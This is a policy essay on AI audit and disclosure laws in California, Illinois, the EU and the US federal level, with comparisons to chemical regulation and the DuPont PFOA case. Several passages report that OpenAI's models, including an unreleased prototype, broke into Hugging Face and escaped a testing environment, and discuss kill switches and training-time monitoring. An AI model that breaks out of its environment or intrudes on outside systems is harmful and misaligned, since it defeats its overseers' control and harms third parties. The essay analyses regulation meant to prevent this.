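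Under AB 1405, an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General. The measure also protects the auditor's employees if they report that the auditor is violating the law, but it does not give them the same protection if they report that the client's chatbot is dangerous.

### Compulsory audits in California and Illinois

Before September 2026, California had never enacted a requirement for independent audits of AI systems. The Assembly committee lists several bills that had such a requirement removed during the legislative process, including SB 53 and SB 243. SB 1119 was the first to be enacted with one, but its audits cover only compliance with its rules on children and chatbots. The first audits are due by 2029, about when AB 1405's registration rule begins. It is unclear whether that rule will apply to them, because AB 1405 does not affect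 audits required by laws that become operative before it does.

Illinois went further on catastrophic risk, becoming the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, and the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, the Attorney General can see their reports, and the company must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

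*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether companies follow their own frameworks for catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or major property damage. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework was vague. The audits would not cover emotional dependence.

### Can an auditor be independent of a company that pays it?

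Under all these laws, the company being audited can choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 requires market rates and forbids any payment that depends on the result, but it does less to stop an auditor from going easy on a company to keep its business. If an audit costs $2 million a year and companies usually keep an auditor for ten years, a damning first report could cost the auditor $18 million in later work, even though its fee for that first year is the same whatever it finds.

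Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, and few people consider those audits worthless. But after the Enron scandal, Congress created a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect those accountants and penalise bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to revoke accreditation. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

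Even with these measures, the developer still pays the evaluator. Anthropic has suggested government funding, or a pool of money that keeps evaluators from depending on any one developer. Anthropic would also let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report, as long as they left out confidential information. A pool seems the better way to deal with repeat business, because a developer could not punish a harsh evaluator by taking its money elsewhere. Someone, preferably not the developers, would still have to decide which evaluators received the money.

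### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Industry groups have called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others said auditors first needed professional standards, credentials and consequences for misconduct. AB 1405 provides some of these, yet many of the same groups opposed it.

The Business Software Alliance's position has also shifted. In 2025 it objected to audits partly because no robust framework governed auditors' conduct. In 2026 it called a framework for verification organisations premature because the legislature had not yet decided which uses of AI needed audits. If each step must wait for the other, neither will happen. As an alternative, the group proposes that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, which would leave developers checking themselves,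 and that international bodies set auditing standards. One international committee has already published more than 20 AI standards.

Oakland Privacy responded more simply to the shortage of auditors, arguing that people will train for the work once someone will pay for it. This is probably right in the long run, but in the short run a sudden legal duty could produce a rush of cheap, superficial audits. The White House Accord's short deadline for hiring auditors could have a similar effect.

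The lack of standards is a more serious problem for social harm. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI often disagreed, and nobody has established how much emotional dependence is acceptable. An auditor would therefore have few criteria for judging whether a chatbot is "safe" for lonely people.

An auditor can verify a factual claim without deciding what is acceptable. If OpenAI says that 0.15% of users show signs of attachment, the auditor can check whether OpenAI applied its definition consistently and counted correctly, and leave a legislature to decide what rate is acceptable. In a 2024 report quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that evaluators without agreed standards "show their work" so that others can evaluate them.

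### Protection for researchers who test models

Academics and independent testers, whom no company has hired, may need to get around a model's safeguards to test them, but developers' terms of service commonly forbid this. A developer can close a researcher's account and may be able to sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover research on a chatbot that flatters a vulnerable user, which is not a security flaw in the ordinary sense.

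Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbors*, legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing that apply only if the person follows established good practice. This condition is meant to keep people from escaping liability by claiming to have been doing research, for example after extracting and publishing users' private conversations. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 contains a safe harbor for outside researchers.

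Protection from lawsuits would not give researchers any data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, but it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right. California's legislature removed a provision from SB 1119 that would have given researchers access to audit data. Researchers can still ask users to donate their conversations, but they cannot tell from volunteers' conversations how common a harm is.

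### Could anyone verify the rate of emotional dependence?

No current audit scheme would require a developer to have a figure like OpenAI's 0.15% checked:

| Scheme | Compulsory for developers? | Would it check the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | No | Only if OpenAI hired a verifier to do so |
| AB 1405 | No; it regulates auditors | No, unless another state law required the figure |
| SB 1119 | Yes, for companion chatbots that children use | No; it checks compliance with duties towards children |
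| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | No; it covers catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | No | Unclear until the standards appear |

The EU's AI Office could demand the underlying data or evaluate the model, but it would have to decide to investigate first.

The check would be possible but laborious. Take the earlier example of a detection system that flags 1,500 people in a million, of whom 800 show the sign in question, and misses another 200. An auditor could estimate the share of false alarms to within about five percentage points by having clinicians read the conversations of 400 flagged users. Missed cases are much harder to find because they make up only about one in 5,000 unflagged users, so a random sample would need around 50,000 users to turn up ten. The auditor could reduce that number by concentrating on users the system nearly flagged, but would still have to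 read many private conversations, which is a good reason for strict rules on access.

Even then, the auditor would have verified only how many people showed signs of attachment. Researchers would have to follow these people outside the chat to learn whether they were seeing their friends less six months later. No American audit scheme gives researchers a right to the data needed to find them.

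## Does disclosure lead to binding rules or take their place?

An auditor's confirmation of a finding does not oblige anyone to act on it. Supporters of disclosure laws expect the evidence these laws produce to lead to stronger rules. Critics expect politicians and companies to treat disclosure as a substitute for those rules. California offers a partial test. Its governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, signed a disclosure law in 2025, and was recommending strict rules by late 2026.

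### The case for starting with disclosure

The main argument for disclosure is that it would ease the evidence dilemma described earlier, in which legislators risk acting too soon or too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommended that developers publish information about their models, outsiders test them, whistleblowers have legal protection, and harm be reported after release. Legislators could then use the resulting evidence to write later rules.

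This approach does not require waiting for a disaster. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. They also count simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries as evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". The people closest to a technology often understand its dangers best, so a government should use their expertise but have somebody independent check what they say. The approach draws partly on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do. The researchers say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

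Developers' research fed into this report. Between the draft of March 2025 and the final version in June, OpenAI wrote in a system card that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues cited both disclosures as signs that the evidence of serious risk had grown. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom later credited the report as a basis for SB 53. This is one of the better-documented paths from developers' findings to a statute, although the statute mostly requires more disclosure.

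Singer and colleagues' November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over developing more capable AI. The study's arguments may be right, but the people behind it are not all detached observers. Some helped design the approach it defends. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write this study, now works at Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers now works at OpenAI.

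### The case against relying on disclosure

Critics such as ARI doubt that the "verify" half of the approach ever became law, and the statute's text supports them. The Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation, but no official is required to routinely check frameworks or risk assessments.

Legislators also made it harder to update the law as evidence came in. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The amended bill replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature recommending changes, so officials can report that a dangerous model falls outside the definition but cannot change the definition themselves. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, so the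 state receives less information about mid-sized companies.

Another problem is that nobody has said how much evidence would be enough to require action. A legislature could decide this in advance, for example by requiring a developer to change its chatbot within 90 days if an audited study finds that the chatbot makes more than one user in 1,000 seriously dependent. SB 53 contains no such rule. Each new finding starts a new political argument, and companies that oppose regulation can always ask for another study.

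Disclosure can also give politicians a reason to move on. A governor who has signed a transparency law can claim to have dealt with AI safety, even if the law changes little. Newsom was more candid about SB 53, which he said "does a little, not enough", according to ARI.

A disclosure law that covers only some harms will also produce lopsided evidence. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly left AI's effects on jobs out of their report, and SB 53 is about catastrophic risk. California will not learn much about unemployment or emotional dependence from this approach, however well it works.

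These objections do not prove that a stronger law was available, and a weak law looks much better if the realistic alternative was no law. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but he still asks what weaker rules could achieve because they may be easier to pass.

### From SB 1047 to the November 2026 proposals

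Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to very expensive models. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to the text on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

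CalMatters reported that Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it would curtail innovation, and formed the expert group at the same time. When the group published its draft report in March 2025, Wiener told CalMatters (2025) that his office was considering which recommendations to include in SB 53, a scaled-down version of his earlier bill. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

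In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. On September 18, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The changes were to include a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). Newsom released the recommendations on November 18.

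| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | November 2026 recommendations (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The developer, subject to a legal duty to take reasonable care | The developer | The state, for all AI companies |
| Independent checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | None required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement | The developer must have a verified way to shut the model down, and the state can order it to do so in an emergency |
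| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days, and mostly only after an injury | A wider range of incidents |

The recommendations would also give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Of the measures in the table, only those in SB 53 are law. California's newer laws on auditors do not require anyone to hire an auditor to check for catastrophic risk, and Newsom's September order instructs only state agencies.

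Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation and says trust must come from "verification, not pinky promises", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Several advocacy groups wanted Newsom to act before then, and some wanted him to call a special session of the legislature to do so.

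The wording of any bill will matter a great deal. According to Newsroom America, Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California instead describes a power to cap it. A ban would bind developers as soon as it took effect, while a power to set a cap would not restrict them until an official used it, possibly against strong opposition from the companies.

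### Did disclosure change Newsom's mind?

The order of events supports the view that disclosure leads to binding rules. California passed a disclosure law, SB 53, and then learned more about the danger. Less than 11 months after the law took effect, the state had proposals that in some ways go further than the vetoed bill. But most of the evidence that changed the debate did not come through SB 53.

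Hugging Face detected the breach and made it public before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Independent researchers exposed other breaches. Kuang describes Newsom's order as a response to public alarm, which grew further in September when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans". In the order, Newsom also mentions apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. OpenAI's own account of the breach was important, but SB 53 did not require the company to publish it.

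SB 53 did help in a more modest way. It defined a reportable incident, so when a serious incident fell outside that definition, the gap was clear and officials had a specific provision to fix. It also required developers to publish safety frameworks, which gave Newsom something for independent evaluators to check. A state without such a law would have had to start from the beginning.

The pessimistic view is that California lost two years. SB 1047's kill switch would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because a kill switch works only if somebody notices that a model has escaped. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion when OpenAI's staff contacted it. Yearly audits might have helped more, if an auditor had examined OpenAI's testing environment and found the flaw.

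SB 1047 might not have guaranteed a report either. Its definition of a safety incident covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if no one was injured. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and lawyers could have argued about that condition, as they later did about a similar one in SB 53.

The sequence gives less reason to expect binding rules on social harm. The incidents in 2026 were sudden, easy to describe and frightening, and California Governor Newsom's office presents the new proposals as a way to prevent catastrophes. It does not mention dependence, self-harm or job losses among the recommendations. State-set standards could in principle cover these harms, but someone would have to write such standards.

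### Why do developers ask for regulation?

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On August 21, 2026, a month after it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements.

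In June, Anthropic had proposed a stronger power that would let governments block the deployment of AI models. But blocking deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the most capable model involved was an unreleased prototype. OpenAI's more modest request addresses the risk from unreleased models more directly.

A company may ask for regulation because it thinks the danger is real, because it wants to reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing incident, or because it wants its competitors to take on burdens it has already accepted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Now that OpenAI has the safeguards in place, a law requiring them of every developer would add relatively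 little to its own burden.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made a similar point a year earlier when it opposed state requirements, writing to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. Kimura also accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. His company specialises in systems for controlling AI, so it might gain customers from the rules he criticises.

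To illustrate the objection, suppose that monitoring costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 4% for one with $500 million and 20% for one with $100 million. The smallest company might have to give up.

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so adding a monitoring duty for those companies would not burden start-ups. The burden on start-ups is a stronger objection to the November recommendations, which propose baseline standards for all AI companies. The legislature could address this by basing the duties on how dangerous a model is, or by paying for small developers' tests. Exempting all small companies would be risky, because a small team can now build a capable model with much less computing power than it once needed.

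A company's support for a general principle is weak evidence of what it will accept in a bill. Both companies' support for the Illinois audit law, and OpenAI's support for SB 1119, is stronger evidence because the duties were already in the text. But OpenAI's August proposals for SB 53 concern security and would not require the company to study or reduce emotional dependence among adults.

### Can a weak rule be worse than none?

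*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) makes a narrower claim than the headlines about it suggest. In July 2026, just after a later version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, several news outlets reported on it under headlines such as PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026), which sounds like an argument against SB 53.

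They use a mathematical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some level, *x*. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice, and raises its safety to a final level, *s*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so in the simplest version revenue equals *s*. If the companies share revenue equally, their profits are:

- developer: *s*/2 − *x*²
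- specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *x*)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it. Without a rule, each company does safety work until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Each stops at 0.25, so the final level is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the companies had already reached. The developer now knows that the specialist must meet this minimum whatever happens, so it can stop doing safety work altogether. It loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist has to do all the safety work itself and barely makes a profit, but that is still better than leaving the market.

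| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. At 0.38, safety falls by almost a quarter. A requirement below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. In this model, a "weak" rule is therefore one that demands less than the companies would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule reduces safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, and they find the same effect when the companies bargain over the split.

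The last row of the table helps explain why companies might sincerely ask for regulation. The developer and the specialist both earn more under the strict rules than under none, but they could not reach this result through a promise alone. If the developer raised safety to 0.5 by itself, the specialist would earn most by adding only another 0.25. The developer's profit would then be 0.125, less than if it had not raised safety at all. A law that binds both companies removes this risk.

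The backfiring effect depends on regulating only the specialist. SB 53 regulates developers, and in one numerical example, regulating the developer alone made the products slightly safer. The model also represents regulation as a minimum safety level with strict penalties, which is very different from a duty to publish a framework. Benjamin Laufer, the lead author, wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model "is not a measure of any existing law".

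The study is more relevant to California's chatbot laws. SB 243 and SB 1119 apply to operators, including small companies that build a companion chatbot on somebody else's model. If the operator must prevent harmful replies, the developer of the underlying model has less reason to do so. OpenAI cannot shift this burden to another company for ChatGPT because it is both developer and operator. A legislature worried about this effect could also require developers to make models safer before selling access to them.

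Disclosure might even reduce the problem. In the model, the specialist can see exactly how safe the developer's product is before deciding what to add, but in practice a small company often can't tell how an AI model behaves after months of conversation with a lonely user. If developers had to publish their findings on dependence, these companies could more easily choose a safer AI model.

### Delay in Europe and challenges in Washington

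Legislatures do not always move from disclosure to stronger rules. The EU enacted binding requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, and then postponed many of them from August 2026 to December 2027. When the European Commission proposed a delay, it argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Until the postponed requirements apply, a job applicant rejected by a biased system has to rely on older laws.

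The EU did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, whose duties consist largely of assessment, documentation and reporting. For now, the EU therefore has more disclosure about AI models and fewer binding requirements for some of their most sensitive uses than it had planned. Nothing suggests that the disclosures caused the postponement of the high-risk rules. Evidence of discrimination had helped justify those rules, but it was not enough to keep them on schedule.

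American states also risk *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Government Technology reported in 2025 that President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The threat of a lawsuit may lead legislators to write weaker laws, even though an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

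Pre-emption is probably the most direct way for disclosure to replace stronger rules. If Congress adopted a law like SB 53 and barred states from going further, California could not enact its November recommendations. ARI criticized SB 53 to argue that it would be inadequate as a national standard. Newsom has asked Congress and the President to adopt California's newer framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America. States could respond to new evidence under a federal minimum but not under a federal maximum.

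Disclosure laws can also be challenged in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, holding that those parts probably compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. A state that required AI developers to publish their views on what counts as unhealthy dependence could face a similar argument. A duty to report test results to a regulator would be easier to defend, because it covers facts and doesn't make the company speak to the public.

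### What chemical companies must hand over

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress passed in 1976, imposes a stricter disclosure duty on companies that make, process or distribute chemicals. If a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), though the agency's guidance generally allows 30 days.

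The duty covers research as well as accidents. A company may have to report an animal experiment or a study of its workers even if nobody has fallen ill yet. Under a similar law for AI, a developer whose study linked its chatbot to self-harm would probably have to report the findings even if nobody had died. It is less clear whether the law would cover the hypothetical study of dependence, because lawyers could dispute whether losing touch with friends is an injury to health.

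DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, shows how such a duty can fail. In 1981 the company learned from blood tests that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, but it did not report this to the EPA. It later found the chemical in public drinking water near its West Virginia plant and did not report that promptly.

The EPA learned of the research through a lawsuit. A farmer whose cattle were dying near the plant sued DuPont in 1999, and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained internal documents in discovery. Bilott sent many of them to the agency in 2001. The EPA brought a case in 2004 for failure to report, and DuPont settled the following year without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. This was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but it came 24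 years after the blood tests and was small for a company with annual sales above $25 billion.

Other companies besides DuPont had unreported findings. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that searched their files for studies they should already have submitted, and it received more than 10,000 reports. Some of the companies may have misunderstood the law, but a duty to report was plainly not enough by itself when the agency was unlikely to discover what was missing.

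Binding limits on PFOA came long after the EPA had the research. In 2006 the agency persuaded DuPont and seven other companies to join a voluntary programme to phase out the chemical by 2015. It set the first enforceable national limit for PFOA in drinking water, four parts per trillion, in April 2024. That was 23 years after Bilott sent the documents and 43 years after DuPont's blood tests. Water companies originally had until 2029 to comply, but in 2025 the EPA said it planned to extend the deadline to 2031.

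The courts produced better evidence and larger payments. To settle a class action by residents, DuPont paid for a health study of about 69,000 people and agreed to let independent epidemiologists decide what it showed. By 2012 they had found a probable link between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease the scientists linked to it, although each resident still had to show that PFOA had caused their own illness. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay about $671 million, roughly 40 times the cost of the EPA settlement, to settle some 3,550 claims.

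An AI developer could make a similar agreement. OpenAI, for example, could settle a group of lawsuits by funding an independent study of several thousand users. The researchers could follow people outside the chat and answer questions that can't be answered from the percentages OpenAI has published. But the plaintiffs would have to wait years for the results, and the chatbot, unlike PFOA, might change several times before the study ended.

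The EPA's slow response also had legal causes. Until Congress amended the law in 2016, the agency usually had to complete a long rule-making process before it could make a company test a chemical. Banning one was even harder. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, one of the best-documented industrial hazards, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome adequate option. Companies had to disclose dangers to a regulator that could often do little about them. California would create the same problem if it expanded incident reporting without adopting the proposed powers to set standards and order a shutdown.

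Congress had anticipated that the EPA might receive alarming research and do nothing. Another section of the 1976 law gives the agency 180 days to respond to information suggesting a significant risk of serious or widespread harm from cancer, genetic mutations or birth defects. It must either begin regulatory action or publish its reasons for finding that the risk is not unreasonable. The EPA has seldom used this provision, partly because the agency itself decides whether the information is serious enough to trigger the deadline. An AI law could avoid that weakness by setting a deadline whenever a developer reports a finding of serious harm. Officials would then have to propose a remedy or explain publicly why none was needed.
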